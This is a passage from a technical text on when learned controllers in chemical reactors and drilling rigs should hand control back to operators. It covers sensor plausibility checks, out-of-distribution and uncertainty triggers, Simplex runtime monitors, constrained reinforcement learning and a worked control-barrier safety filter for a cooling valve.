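The first check on a sensor is whether its readings are physically possible. With d no higher than 0.8, the example reactor cannot heat faster than 2 °C a minute even with the valve closed, so a jump of 10 °C in a minute points to a faulty thermometer. A sensor that drifts slowly passes this test, so plants also compare sensors with each other. If two thermometers differ by 2 °C, one is wrong, but the comparison doesn't show which. A third can usually identify the faulty one, unless two of them share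 a fault such as a bad power supply.

Software can also compare a reading with the value that other measurements imply. Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, did this for an AI model supervising a simulated chemical plant. The software looked for mismatches in material balances and between instruments that should agree, and reported a mismatch only if it exceeded twice its usual variation over the previous four hours. This filters out ordinary noise, but a slowly growing fault also increases the "usual" variation, so it may never exceed the threshold.

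In the example reactor, the temperature trend and the valve position together give d. If the thermometer drifts upward by 0.1 °C a minute, the calculation shows extra heat of 0.1, as it would if the heat were real. Distinguishing thermometer drift from real heat requires another measurement.

### Conditions the controller did not learn

Other triggers are meant to detect when a learned controller is operating in conditions unlike those it was trained on. Out-of-distribution detectors score how much the current measurements differ from the training data. In their review *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025) distinguish three problems that the term "out-of-distribution" covers: the system may be outside the conditions its designers planned for, it may be within those conditions but in a region with too little training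 data, or the model may have failed to learn from adequate data.

For the example reactor, these could be a new raw material, a heat release that has occurred twice in ten years, and a common start-up pattern that the model never learned. A detector that compares measurements with training data has a fair chance of catching the first two. It will probably miss the start-up pattern, because the measurements resemble the training data and only the controller's response is wrong.

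Unfamiliar conditions may also be harmless. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers use as a benchmark, has several operating modes. *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection through Mass Repulsing Optimal Transport* (2025) warns that a detector trained in one mode may not work in another. Such a detector could trigger a takeover request every time a plant changed product.

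A detector's scores can also drift within a single normal run. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the errors of learned models typically rise late in a sequence. If a tester compares scores before and after a fault in the same run, they may mistake a rise that would have happened anyway for a response to the fault. A fairer test compares the faulty run with a normal one at the same stage. For the same reason, a threshold that works in steady production may be wrong near the end of a batch.

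Model uncertainty is a related signal that the system should hand back control. A common way to estimate it is to train an ensemble, which is several copies of a model with different starting points, and measure how much their answers differ. If five copies recommend valve openings between 58% and 62%, the estimated uncertainty is low; if they range from 40% to 95%, it is high. But the copies usually learn from the same data, so they can all give the same wrong answer.

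Someone still has to choose the level of uncertainty that starts a transfer. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) gives a procedure for a learned controller on a local electricity network. Using data kept out of training, it compares the controller with a reference policy and marks as critical the states in which the controller does worse by more than a set amount. It then chooses a tolerable miss rate ε and sets the threshold τ so that

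share of critical states with uncertainty below τ = ε

If there are 200 critical states and ε is 5%, the trigger misses ten of them because their uncertainty is below the threshold. A conventional optimisation program takes control when uncertainty is above the threshold. The rule limits missed critical states but not false triggers. If 30% of harmless states are also above the threshold, the program will take control in all of those too. The miss rate also holds only if future critical states resemble those in the test data.

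### Predicted limits and conflicting systems

A trigger can also be based on how soon the plant is projected to reach a limit. Alhazmi's software divides the distance to each limit by the current rate of change, the same calculation that showed the example reactor would take 14 minutes to go from 88 °C to the trip. If the rate is smaller than its statistical error, the software reports the quantity as stable, so that noise does not produce a countdown.

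While the controller is compensating for extra heat, the temperature stays flat and the time to the limit looks infinite. The designer should therefore also calculate the time until the cooling valve is fully open. If the valve is at 80% and opening by one percentage point a minute, it will be fully open in 20 minutes.

A straight-line forecast also misses a reaction that is speeding up. Simulation can do better, but only for disturbances included in the model. Alhazmi reports that the forward simulation, which did not include the true disturbance, sometimes predicted that an action was safe, but the action later contributed to a trip. Each action passed its own check, but the trouble built up over a sequence of actions.

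When two suppliers' systems estimate the same quantity, the difference between their estimates can be a trigger. A reasonable test is whether it exceeds some multiple k of their combined uncertainty:

|a − b| > k × √(σ_a² + σ_b²)

Suppose one system estimates the pressure at the bottom of a well at 300 bar, with an uncertainty of 3 bar, and another estimates it at 312 bar, with an uncertainty of 4 bar. The estimates differ by 12 bar and their combined uncertainty is 5 bar. That difference is enough to start a handback if k is 2, which sets the threshold at 10 bar, but not if k is 3, which sets it at 15 bar. The test requires both suppliers to state their uncertainties honestly. It also fails if both systems rely on the same faulty gauge, because both estimates will then share its error.

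Suppliers may not describe faults in comparable terms. *Drilling Systems Automation* notes that rig control systems detect and recover from faults in different ways. It proposes a common data model for describing what each rig system can detect and do, so that outside applications can adapt to that system. In the most advanced version, the application can also configure the rig's behaviour. A common model would make conflicts between systems easier to find, but someone would still have to work out which system was right. When systems disagree, it is therefore often better to prompt the operator to check a measurement than to start a full handback.

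### When automatic recovery fails

The control system can deal with many faults itself, without handing back control. It does so using what DWIS calls fault detection, isolation and recovery functions. These detect an abnormal condition, respond immediately to keep the process as safe as possible, identify and isolate the cause, and then restore normal operation.

*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes how NORCE's system handles a pack-off, in which debris blocks the space between the pipe and the well wall.

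1. *Detection.* The system compares the measured pump pressure with the pressure its model predicts. Gauges along the well would be better, but most rigs send downhole readings to the surface as slow pulses in the drilling fluid. The surface gauge responds sooner, although it also reacts to a blockage inside the pipe, which is harmless to the surrounding rock.
2. *Immediate response.* The system slows the pumps and, if the bit is on the bottom, lifts it so that drilling produces no more cuttings.
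3. *Isolation.* The pressure's response to the lower flow shows how bad the blockage is. Unless it has to stop the pumps altogether, the system calculates a flow that will not overload the rock below the blockage. It may repeat this step several times if conditions get worse.
4. *Recovery.* Once the flow is stable, the system moves the pipe up and down to wear the debris away.

If isolation or recovery fails, DWIS allows the failure to start safe mode management, and the driller takes over. The designer has to define failure precisely, with a limit on attempts or time. Otherwise, the system could keep trying while the hole deteriorates, leaving the driller with a worse well and less time to respond. Notifying the driller when the system first detects a problem would also help, because diagnosis could begin while the automatic recovery is still running.

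These functions also work under manual control, so a driller who takes over a blocked well should still have the pressure protection.

Automatic recovery can be very reliable when the fault is well defined. *Recovery Control* (Auld, Hopwood et al., 2024) describes a system that detects when a downhole drilling motor has stalled and then frees it. Its developers report that in two years of internal testing it missed no stalls, made no false detections, and was nearly always faster than the driller. But a stall has a specific definition that software can test for, so these results are little evidence of how well a detector would recognise something as vague as "unfamiliar conditions".

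### Switching while recovery is still possible

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, offers a more rigorous way to decide when to switch. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes it as a software architecture for high-assurance process control. An unverified, high-performance controller runs the plant. A monitor gives control to a simpler, verified backup when the plant is about to leave the region from which the backup could still recover it. The monitor needs no information about how the unverified controller works, so the architecture is attractive for machine learning.

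*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) defines that region. Let x be the state of the plant. The recoverable set is

R = {x : if the backup takes over at x, the plant stays within its limits from then on}

The monitor allows a command u only if every state the plant could reach under u before the next check is in R. Otherwise, the backup takes over. A common shortcut, according to *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020), is to shrink R by a margin based on the fastest possible change and the time between checks, and switch to the backup when the plant leaves the smaller region.

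A plant can be within its limits even when no control action can keep it there. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not yet hit anything but cannot brake in time.

In the example reactor, let the backup open the cooling valve fully, with the usual four minutes before the cooling takes effect, and let the monitor check once a minute. Let r be the rate of heating under the proposed command, or the present rate if that is higher. If the reactor is heating and d stays constant, the monitor can allow the command when

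T + (1 + 4) × r < 95 and d ≤ 0.8

When the temperature is 88 °C and d is 0.5, a command to hold the valve at 60% gives 88 + 5 × 0.5 = 90.5 °C, so the monitor allows it. A command to close the valve gives 88 + 5 × 1.7 = 96.5 °C, so the backup takes over.

The condition on d marks the limit of what full cooling can handle. If d is 0.9, the reactor is outside R even at its normal 80 °C. A backup that also stopped the feed could recover from more states, so R depends on the backup as well as on the plant. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) makes the related point that the switching rule can be only as good as the description of the backup's recoverable region. Simple formulas like the one used here are quick to compute, but they fail if the underlying model is wrong, and they may trigger the switch too early if the model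 is too cautious.

In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace advance verification of the backup with checks during operation. They prove that the method is safe and apply it in case studies of robot coordination and collision avoidance between F-16 aircraft. A designer could then use a more capable backup, such as a neural network, but the system would need more computation while the plant is running.

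In all these versions the backup is a machine. If the operator were the backup, the condition would have to use 13 minutes instead of four, to cover the time the operator and the cooling need together. With d at 0.5 and the valve at 60%, the monitor would have to switch to the backup at 88 °C. A command to close the valve would fail the test at any temperature above about 71 °C, which includes normal running. An operator therefore cannot be the backup for a controller that is free to close the valve. The basic control system has to take over the valve first and hold the plant steady while the operator prepares to take control.

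The monitor can stay on after the handback, because an operator is also an unverified controller. Hobbs and colleagues describe a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn in 2016. The aircraft dived, and the pilot did not respond to the cockpit warnings or the instructor's radio calls. An automatic system then pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The next table shows why one trigger is not enough. In both faults, d jumps to 0.5 °C a minute and the valve stays at 60%. In the first, the controller's command has frozen. In the second, the controller is working, but the thermometer it shares with the monitor is stuck at 80 °C. A second thermometer is working in both cases.

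| Trigger | Command frozen at 60% | Thermometer stuck at 80 °C |
|---|---|---|
| No message for 10 seconds | Never | Never |
| Thermometers differ by 2 °C | Never | After 4 min |
| 20 minutes or less to 95 °C | After 10 min | Never |
| Simplex condition no longer met | After 25 min | Never |

After 25 minutes, the backup can still save the plant, but the operator has only five minutes before the trip. The request to the operator therefore needs an earlier trigger, such as the time left before the limit is reached. The monitor also needs its own thermometer.

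### Foreseeing a handback

Some handbacks are predictable long before any measurement looks wrong. *Safe Handover in Mixed-Initiative Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2020) proposes a way to find them in automated driving.

The design combines two older AI techniques. Automated planning uses a simplified model of the car and its possible actions to predict where its current decisions will lead. Description logic, a formal language for facts and rules about a subject, is then used to check the predicted sequence of states against descriptions of dangerous road situations. The number and severity of the matches determine how critical the route is. If the route is too critical, the planner looks for an alternative that avoids both the danger and the handover. If it finds no alternative, the car can request a takeover early and explain why.

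Wiehr and colleagues implemented a framework that takes its data from AirSim, an open-source vehicle simulator, but they only proposed an experiment with people. Drivers in a simulator would do a second task and then have to take over after a beep alone, a beep with an earlier request, a beep with a later explanation, or all three. The experiment was only a proposal, so the paper gives no evidence that drivers take over better with the extra notice.

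The idea suits process plants, where many changes are scheduled in advance. If a change of raw material in 40 minutes will raise d to 0.7 in the example reactor, the valve will have to open to 95%, above the 90% at which the earlier specification requires a takeover request. A planner could make the request now, or propose a slower feed that keeps the valve below 90%. The planner could not predict a leak, a broken sensor or any danger that nobody had described to it. Alhazmi's later system also simulates the plant's future, but uses the simulation to choose a corrective action rather than to give a person more warning.

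### False triggers and late triggers

A more sensitive trigger gives earlier notice but also starts more handbacks for no reason. Suppose a monitor checks the example reactor once a minute, and each check has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm. A day has 1,440 checks, so the operator gets

1,440 × 0.001 ≈ 1.4 false handbacks a day

One remedy is to require three exceedances in a row. If the errors are independent, the chance of three together is 0.001³, or one in a billion, and a false handback would occur about once in 1,900 years. However, this rule delays the handback by two minutes, during which the temperature rises by 1 °C at 0.5 °C a minute. With the alarm at 88 °C, that delay is too long because the operator's margin was only one minute. At 85 °C, it reduces the margin from seven minutes to five.

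But sensor errors are correlated over time. A thermometer that reads too high now will probably read too high a minute later. Suppose each false exceedance has an 80% chance of continuing at the next check, with the overall rate still at 0.1%. False exceedances then come in runs, about 0.29 a day, and 64% of the runs last at least three checks, so the operator gets a false handback about every five and a half days. Under this assumption, waiting for three exceedances prevents only about a third of the false handbacks that a single-exceedance rule would cause.

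Checking every ten seconds would shorten the delay to 20 seconds, but readings so close together are even more likely to share an error. It is better to use the extra time to check a different source. If the second thermometer or the valve position supports the alarm, the case for a handback is much stronger than if the same thermometer gives the same reading again.

A drilling system can also improve the trade-off by updating the estimate behind its threshold. NORCE's system predicts the load on the hook from an estimate of friction in the well, adds a safety margin (two tons in one example) and responds if the measured load exceeds the total. If the friction estimate is too low, the system responds to normal loads. If it is too high, the system avoids these false alarms but, as *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* explains, does not properly protect the well. Friction also changes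 between measurements while the estimate stays the same. When the uncertainty grew in simulation, the system recommended a friction test, in which the rig lifts and lowers the pipe to update the estimate. A better estimate reduces both kinds of error, whereas moving the threshold reduces one and increases the other. However, the test takes time and can cause the pipe to stick.

The designer can also match the response to the strength of the evidence. One exceedance might trigger a notice on the operator's screen, and three might start the handback. A lost connection should trigger the transfer of valve control at once, because waiting for confirmation leaves the plant without a controller.

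### How well the detectors work

Recent results suggest that uncertainty detectors are useful but become less reliable when conditions change, which is when a plant most needs them. *DEPLOY-RL* (Jang, Baek and colleagues, 2026) tested methods for deciding whether a learned controller is safe enough to put into service, using simulations of a paper mill and the Tennessee Eastman plant. Of the controllers approved by an ensemble-based check, 8.6% then failed, compared with 4.4% of those approved by the paper's own method, which concentrates its tests near the boundary between safe and unsafe conditions.

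That figure rose to 7.2% when operating conditions differed from the expected ones by 10%, and to 19.4% when they differed by 30%. Regular recalibration reduced the 19.4% to 9.2%. When errors were correlated over time, the failure rate was 8.2%, which an adapted method reduced to 6.1%. These checks are done before a controller enters service, so the percentages are not error rates for a trigger on a running plant. But a trigger calibrated on past data faces the same problem when conditions change, so a plant should recalibrate it after any lasting change in equipment or materials.

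Alhazmi's results raise the possibility that plants could need far fewer handbacks. In 39 simulated runs of the Tennessee Eastman plant with no person involved, a general-purpose language model (Claude Sonnet 5) supervised the basic controls and could change setpoints or switch on ready-made protective functions. It kept the plant within its safety limits every time, while the basic controls alone failed to do so in 15 runs.

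However, across four versions of the system, the AI intervened in 42 of 60 simulated runs that required no intervention. It did no serious harm in 41 of those 42 runs, but in the other it disturbed the liquid levels until the plant tripped.

Alhazmi acknowledges that the test also included only situations that a ready-made function could address, and it made no comparison with human operators. A fixed table of rules kept the plant within limits just as well as the supervisor did, although it was much worse at identifying the cause. Situations that no ready-made function can address are the most likely to reach an operator, so a plant with such a supervisor would still need a trigger for handing them over.

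One of the failures suggests that a change of diagnosis could be a trigger for handing back control. The AI first diagnosed the fault correctly, then changed to a wrong diagnosis and acted on it until the plant tripped. If the system had handed back control when the diagnosis changed, an operator could have looked at the plant before the AI acted on the new diagnosis.

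## Building process limits into the control algorithm

Every trigger reacts to a problem that has already begun. Designers can also make problems rarer and slower to develop by building knowledge of the process into the controller. They can add this knowledge in four places, which differ in how much they guarantee.

| Place | What it guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed actions | The controller cannot issue a command that is not on the list | A listed command may be wrong in the present conditions |
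| Objective | Nothing at any particular moment, only that danger counts against a plan | The controller may accept a danger because the expected gain is larger |
| Structure of the controller | Commands come from a procedure or a conventional controller that engineers already know | The learned settings may suit the plant badly |
| Check on the output | The plant stays within a limit, provided that the model, the sensors and the equipment behave as assumed | Any of the three may fail |

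### Restricting the allowed actions

The worst fault in the example reactor so far has been a learned controller that closes the cooling valve, because the reactor can then trip before the operator can respond. If the basic control system raises any learned command below 40% to 40%, and the extra heat release d is 0.5 °C a minute, the fastest heating falls from 1.7 to 0.9 °C a minute. The reactor then takes almost 17 minutes to trip instead of nine. The rule works however badly the controller misjudges the situation, because it does not depend on anything the controller has learned.

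The floor also means the operator could serve as a backup again. With a 40% floor, the reactor passes the Simplex test for switching to an operator at temperatures up to about 82 °C, compared with about 71 °C when the controller could close the valve.

The floor makes the controller less flexible. If the reaction weakened until d was −0.5, holding the temperature steady would require the valve to be at 35%, but the floor would keep it open wider than that and the reactor would slowly cool. A floor that suits steady production may therefore be wrong during shutdown, so the designer has to set one for each operating phase.

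NORCE's autonomous drilling system, described in *Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling*, restricts its decision algorithm to choosing between whole operations. The rig control system handles the individual machine commands. The algorithm can keep drilling at the planned pace or slow down by 10, 20, 30 or 40 seconds a metre. It can also order a friction test, or reciprocation, which means moving the pipe up and down while pumping and rotating to clear the hole.

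The friction test and the reciprocation both require the rig to lift the pipe, so they need room above the hoisting block, the pulley assembly that carries the pipe. The block descends as the bit drills ahead. While the block is higher than 15 m, the algorithm can choose only among the five drilling speeds. Between 15 m and 5 m, it can also add a friction test, a reciprocation, both or neither, which makes 20 choices. Below 5 m, the crew has to add a length of pipe soon. The algorithm still has 20 choices, but the test and the reciprocation now take place as part of adding the pipe. They take less time then because the rig has to lift the bit off the bottom anyway.

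These rules prevent the algorithm from ordering a lift when there is no room for one. They still allow it to choose full drilling speed at any time, even in a well where drilling fast is dangerous, so another mechanism has to steer it away from that choice.

### Weighing danger in the objective

The NORCE system does this through its objective, the shortest expected time to the planned depth. For a plan made up of actions a, with possible incidents e, the formula is

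expected time = Σ t(a) + Σ P(e) × m(e)

where t is how long an action takes, P is the probability of an incident and m is the time needed to deal with it.

As a hypothetical example, suppose drilling the next stretch takes 60 minutes at full speed, with a 10% chance of an incident that adds five hours. At a slower pace it takes 75 minutes, and the chance drops to 2%. The expected time is 60 + 0.10 × 300 = 90 minutes at full speed and 75 + 0.02 × 300 = 81 minutes at the slower pace, so the system slows down. If the chance of an incident at full speed were only 4%, the expected time would be 72 minutes and the system would drill at full speed.

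In the second case, the system accepts a known 4% chance of an incident. That may be sensible if the incident is a stuck pipe, but an objective measured in hours counts an incident that could injure someone only as a long delay. A designer could add a very large penalty for injury, but the result would then depend on a probability that nobody can estimate well, so a fixed limit is safer for dangers like these.

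### How the drilling system looks ahead

Each drilling decision affects later ones. Reciprocating now takes time but may prevent a stuck pipe an hour later. To account for this, the NORCE team modelled the problem as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical description of a series of decisions with uncertain results. The model consists of the possible states of the system, the available actions, the cost of each action in each state, and the probability of each possible next state, which depends only on the present state and action.

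A policy π is a rule that assigns an action to every state. If s is the present state, s′ the next one and C the cost, the expected cost of following the policy to the end of the section is

U(s) = C(s, π(s)) + expected value of U(s′)

The system looks for the policy that minimizes U in every state. It starts with rough values of U and repeatedly recalculates each one from the values one step later until they converge.

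The hard part is deciding what the state should contain. Including the pressure, temperature and amount of cuttings all along the well would make the calculation too large to finish. The NORCE team reduced the state to the depth of the hole and six friction values. Three describe how strongly the real well resists the pipe sliding, the pipe turning, and the fluid flowing up around the pipe. The other three are the system's estimates of the same quantities.

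The state must include both the real and estimated friction values because the rig's automatic protection interrupts the work when the real friction is too far above the estimate. Nobody can measure the real values continuously, so the system fits a straight line to past estimates and treats the real friction as a range around that line. The policy accounts for the whole range, which is why it sometimes recommends a friction test.

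The system also needs an estimate of how each action affects friction. The team obtained this by running randomly chosen actions in a drilling simulator set up to match the planned well. Five days of computing produced ten simulated sections and about 100 examples of each type of action. That is enough to estimate an average effect but not rare ones, because a result with a 1% chance of occurring has a 37% chance of never appearing in 100 examples (0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37). The team specified the risks of serious incidents, such as a stuck pipe, in a separate model instead of learning them from data, because these incidents come from interactions that are difficult to simulate.

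The system can show the driller the most probable plan, but the well may develop differently at any step, and the plan changes if it does. If each of ten steps had an 80% chance of going as expected, there would be only an 11% chance that all ten did. A driller who takes over halfway through should treat the displayed plan as one possibility among many.

### Keeping setpoints inside the safe operating envelope

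Once the algorithm has chosen an operation, the rig control system converts it into setpoints for the pumps, rotation and hoist. The safe operating envelope applies at this stage. It is the set of commands and plant conditions that the process and equipment can tolerate at a given moment. Under DWIS, the rig control system combines the limits that protect the well with those that protect the equipment.

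*Autonomous Decision-Making While Drilling* describes three sets of limits that protect the well:

- *Pipe speed.* With the pumps on, the permitted speed depends on the flow and the rotation. With the pumps off, it depends on how long the fluid has been gelling.
- *Flow.* The system calculates the highest flow that will not fracture the rock, given the depth, temperature, cuttings and pipe movement. It also limits how quickly the pumps may speed up or slow down.
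- *Drilling speed.* The system tries combinations of weight on the bit, rotation and flow. It rejects any that would buckle the pipe, let cuttings build up, or take the pressure outside the range that the rock or the pumps can stand. It then picks the fastest of those left, normally changing one setting at a time by a limited amount.

If the decision algorithm requests a flow above the calculated maximum, the system reduces it to that maximum. As long as the maximum is right, the pumps will not receive a flow that breaks the rock, even if the algorithm misjudges the value of drilling fast.

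That maximum comes from models that the system updates one to five times a second. The model of how the bit cuts rock needs constant correction because the rock changes with depth. The system runs many versions of that model and relies more on those that match the latest measurements. If the bit meets a hard layer, all of them may be wrong for a while, so the system also monitors the weight on the bit while it is controlling drilling speed. If the weight passes its maximum, the system stops following the speed setpoint and holds the weight at the maximum, even before the rock model has adjusted.

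### What the simulated tests showed

The NORCE team tested the system on a simulated well connected to an industrial drilling control system. The task was to drill a 300 m section ending at a depth of 1,300 m, with the well tilted 60 degrees from vertical. In two runs whose starting conditions differed only slightly, the system recommended reciprocation only in the worse case. In another example, the plan included several reciprocations near the end of the section, but the system dropped them when the team assumed that the well had turned out better than expected partway through.

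The system's decisions therefore respond to conditions in a sensible direction. The team reported no comparison with a driller or a simpler rule, so the examples do not show that the system has fewer incidents than either would. The well was also easy in some respects. Clearing the cuttings was not a particular problem, and an increase in flow resistance hardly affected the pump pressure, so incidents caused by pressure played little part. Real measurements contain more noise than simulated ones. The system also left out pipe vibration and managed pressure drilling.

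The arrangement of the protections matters more to someone designing a handback than these results do. The envelope, like safe mode management, runs in the rig control system, so it keeps working if the decision algorithm fails.

### Why a penalty guarantees nothing

The drilling system calculates its policy from a model that people specified. In reinforcement learning, the controller instead learns a policy by trial and error, usually in a simulator, to maximize a numerical reward. The obvious way to teach it a safety limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever it crosses the limit.

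If running the example reactor above 94 °C earns five extra points a minute and incurs a penalty of three, the controller will learn to exceed that temperature. A penalty of ten removes that incentive, but only in situations that occurred often enough in training for the controller to learn from them. If the penalty is enormous, the controller may learn to do almost nothing.

Some methods adjust the penalty automatically, raising it during training until violations fall below a target, which is usually an average. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, distinguish limits that hold on average from limits that hold at every step, and find that process plants typically need the latter, both during training and afterwards. A reactor that spends ten minutes above its limit in one batch and none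 in the other 99 averages 0.1 minutes a batch, which might easily meet the target.

Training a controller with a safety limit does not guarantee that it will obey the limit. *SB-TRPO* (2025) compares methods on seven simulated robot tasks. PPO-Lagrangian, a common method with an automatically adjusted penalty, achieved a probability of safe behaviour between 0.45 and 0.86. Constrained policy optimisation was safer on every task, at 0.77 or above, but earned a negative reward on five of the seven. The tasks involve pushing objects and reaching goals, so these probabilities cannot be applied to a reactor.

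Bloor and colleagues also describe stronger methods. Some train the controller against a tighter limit than the real one, so that the real limit holds with high probability. The gap between the two limits depends on how uncertain the model is. Other methods solve a small optimisation problem at every step and consider only commands that satisfy the constraints. This second group no longer relies on the reward for safety and closely resembles the output check derived below.

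### Learning inside a fixed procedure

Many chemical batches follow a recipe, such as filling the vessel to a certain level, holding a temperature for a certain time, and then moving to the next phase. Engineers choose the numbers in the recipe, and conventional controllers carry it out. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Brandner and Lucia (2025) kept the recipe and used reinforcement learning only to choose its numbers.

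They tested the idea on a simulated industrial reactor that makes a polymer. The recipe has three phases and 14 adjustable values, including how fast to increase the feed, what temperature to aim for, how strongly the temperature controller should react, and when to end a phase. For comparison, they trained 288 controllers that commanded the feed and the cooling water directly. The reward for both kinds of controller included a large penalty for breaking a limit.

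Only 58 of the 288 direct controllers finished all 50 test batches within the five hours allowed for each. Of those 58, only two broke limits in fewer than 5% of the states the reactor passed through, and the better one broke them in 1.54%. The selected recipe-based controllers broke no limits in their 50 batches and finished more than an hour faster on average than a hand-tuned recipe with fixed numbers.

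Both kinds of controller trained with a penalty, so the recipe's structure probably explains most of the difference. The recipe still does not guarantee that no batch will fail. If the batches are independent, zero failures in 50 is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%. The tests also used the same simulated reactor as the training, and Brandner and Lucia have not yet tried the method on a real plant.

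The recipe also helps at a handback because the operator can read what the controller was doing. An operator could have written an instruction like "Phase 2, feed increasing, temperature setpoint 80 °C, next phase when the feed reaches its maximum." If the learned part stops, the conventional temperature controllers continue with their last settings. But the learned part sets the numbers only before each phase, so the conventional controllers handle any disturbance during the phase. They track a setpoint and have no built-in rule about the highest safe temperature.

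Engineers can go further and remove the learned part before the plant starts. *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses the learned controller only to find good settings. The simulated plant has one main output and three controls. One control moves the output, and the other two mostly affect energy use and wear. A PID controller, the standard conventional type, responds to the present error, the accumulated error and how fast the error is changing. It can manage the first control well but has no method for setting the other two.

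The researchers trained three types of learning algorithm 50 times each. With two of them, the controller either solved the task or got stuck on a bad solution, depending on the random starting point. In one failed run, it drove the output to 100 when the target was 70. The best learned controller had found unusual constant values for the two secondary controls. The researchers fixed those controls at these values, retuned the PID controller and used it to control the rest.

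| Controller | Total reward (closer to zero is better) |
|---|---|
| PID alone | −291.56 |
| Best learned controller | −204.92 |
| PID with the learned constants | −203.46 |

The hybrid performed about as well as the best learned controller, without the risk that a particular training run had failed. No learned controller runs in the plant, so the operator takes over from an ordinary PID loop. However, Gu and colleagues tested only one setpoint change, and constants that suit it might work poorly for others. The reward covers accuracy, energy and wear but no safety limit. Gu and colleagues also all work for the company that funded the study, which sells AI for manufacturing. Their result is a good reason to ask whether a plant needs to run a learned controller continuously, but it provides little evidence about safety.

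### Deriving a filter for the cooling valve

A safety filter sits between the controller and the equipment. It checks each proposed command and changes it only as much as needed to keep the process within its limits. Because the filter acts only on commands, it works with any controller, even one whose internal workings are not understood.

Suppose the example reactor must stay below 94 °C, one degree under the trip. Let h be the remaining distance to that limit:

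h = 94 − T

A filter that waited until h was zero would act too late. Instead, it can limit how fast the distance shrinks, and make the limit stricter as the reactor gets closer. Here the temperature may rise each minute by at most a tenth of the remaining distance. Using the reactor's formula for the rate of heating, with v as the valve opening in percent, the condition is

d + 0.02 × (60 − v) ≤ 0.1 × (94 − T)

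Solving for the valve gives the smallest opening that the filter can accept:

v ≥ 60 + 50 × [d − 0.1 × (94 − T)]

At 90 °C, four degrees remain, so the temperature may rise by at most 0.4 °C a minute. If d is 0.5 and the learned controller proposes 55%, the reactor would heat by 0.6 °C a minute, which is too fast. The formula gives 60 + 50 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 65, so the filter sends 65% instead. If d may be as high as 0.7, the filter sends 75%. A proposal of 80% would pass unchanged in both cases.

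| Temperature | Fastest permitted rise (°C a minute) | Smallest opening if d = 0.5 | Smallest opening if d = 0.7 | Largest d that a fully open valve can handle under the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 °C | 1.4 | 15% | 25% | 2.2 |
| 85 °C | 0.9 | 40% | 50% | 1.7 |
| 90 °C | 0.4 | 65% | 75% | 1.2 |
| 92 °C | 0.2 | 75% | 85% | 1.0 |
| 94 °C | 0 | 85% | 95% | 0.8 |

If the controller kept proposing 55% with d at 0.5, the filter would gradually open the valve towards 85%, which would exactly cancel the extra heat. The temperature would be about 92.5 °C after ten minutes and 93.8 °C after thirty.

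The function h is an example of a control barrier function. In general, h is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge, and at every point in the region the equipment must be able to carry out some command for which

dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a safety framework for laboratories that run experiments automatically, gives α(h) = γh as a common choice. The reactor uses γ = 0.1 per minute. Out of all the commands that meet the condition, the filter picks the one closest to the proposal. With a single valve this is simple arithmetic. With several valves and limits, a computer has to solve a small optimisation problem each time, and every limit must hold at once.

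γ determines how early the filter intervenes. With γ at 0.2, the permitted rise at 90 °C would be 0.8 °C a minute, and the filter would let the proposed 55% through. With γ at 0.05, the permitted rise would be 0.2 °C a minute, and the filter would send 75% instead. With a larger γ, the filter intervenes less often but needs stronger corrections near the limit, and the equipment has to be able to deliver them.

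The learned controller must still lose control at 90 °C, as required earlier, even with the 94 °C limit in place. The filter belongs in the basic control system, where it can keep checking commands from whoever controls the valve next.

### When no command is good enough

At 90 °C, a fully open valve satisfies the condition only if d is no more than 1.2. If d is higher, the filter has no acceptable command to send, and the plant must leave automatic control. The basic control system should then open the valve fully, stop the feed and call the operator.

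But waiting until d passes 1.2 would be a mistake. Suppose d is 1.0. At 90 °C, the filter requires the valve to be only 90% open. About seven minutes later, the reactor reaches 92 °C and the valve is fully open, so the filter can do nothing more. The temperature continues to rise by 0.2 °C a minute and reaches the trip after another 15 minutes. An operator who takes over once the valve is fully open cannot help by opening it further.

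The mistake lies in the choice of h. The definition requires a workable command everywhere in the safe region, including at its edge. At 94 °C the permitted rise is zero, and full cooling can achieve that only if d is 0.8 or less. For any larger d, the distance to 94 °C is not a valid barrier function, although the filter will appear to work for a while. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes barrier functions as easy to use and identifies finding one that is valid within the limits of the equipment as the main difficulty of the method.

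The plant should therefore start the handback as soon as its estimate of d exceeds 0.8, even if the temperature is still normal. Letting the filter cut the feed as well as open the valve would also help, because it would then have an acceptable command in more conditions. *Safe-SDL* includes adding reagents among the controls of a chemical reactor, along with heating and cooling.

A filter can also hide a failing controller. While the filter corrects a 55% command to 65%, then to 75%, the temperature rises slowly and the operator may see nothing unusual. The screen should show the proposed command beside the one sent, and a correction that lasts more than a minute or two should trigger a request to the operator.

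### Errors in the model and the sensors

A filter's guarantee is a mathematical result about a model of the plant. In the example reactor, small errors are enough to break it.

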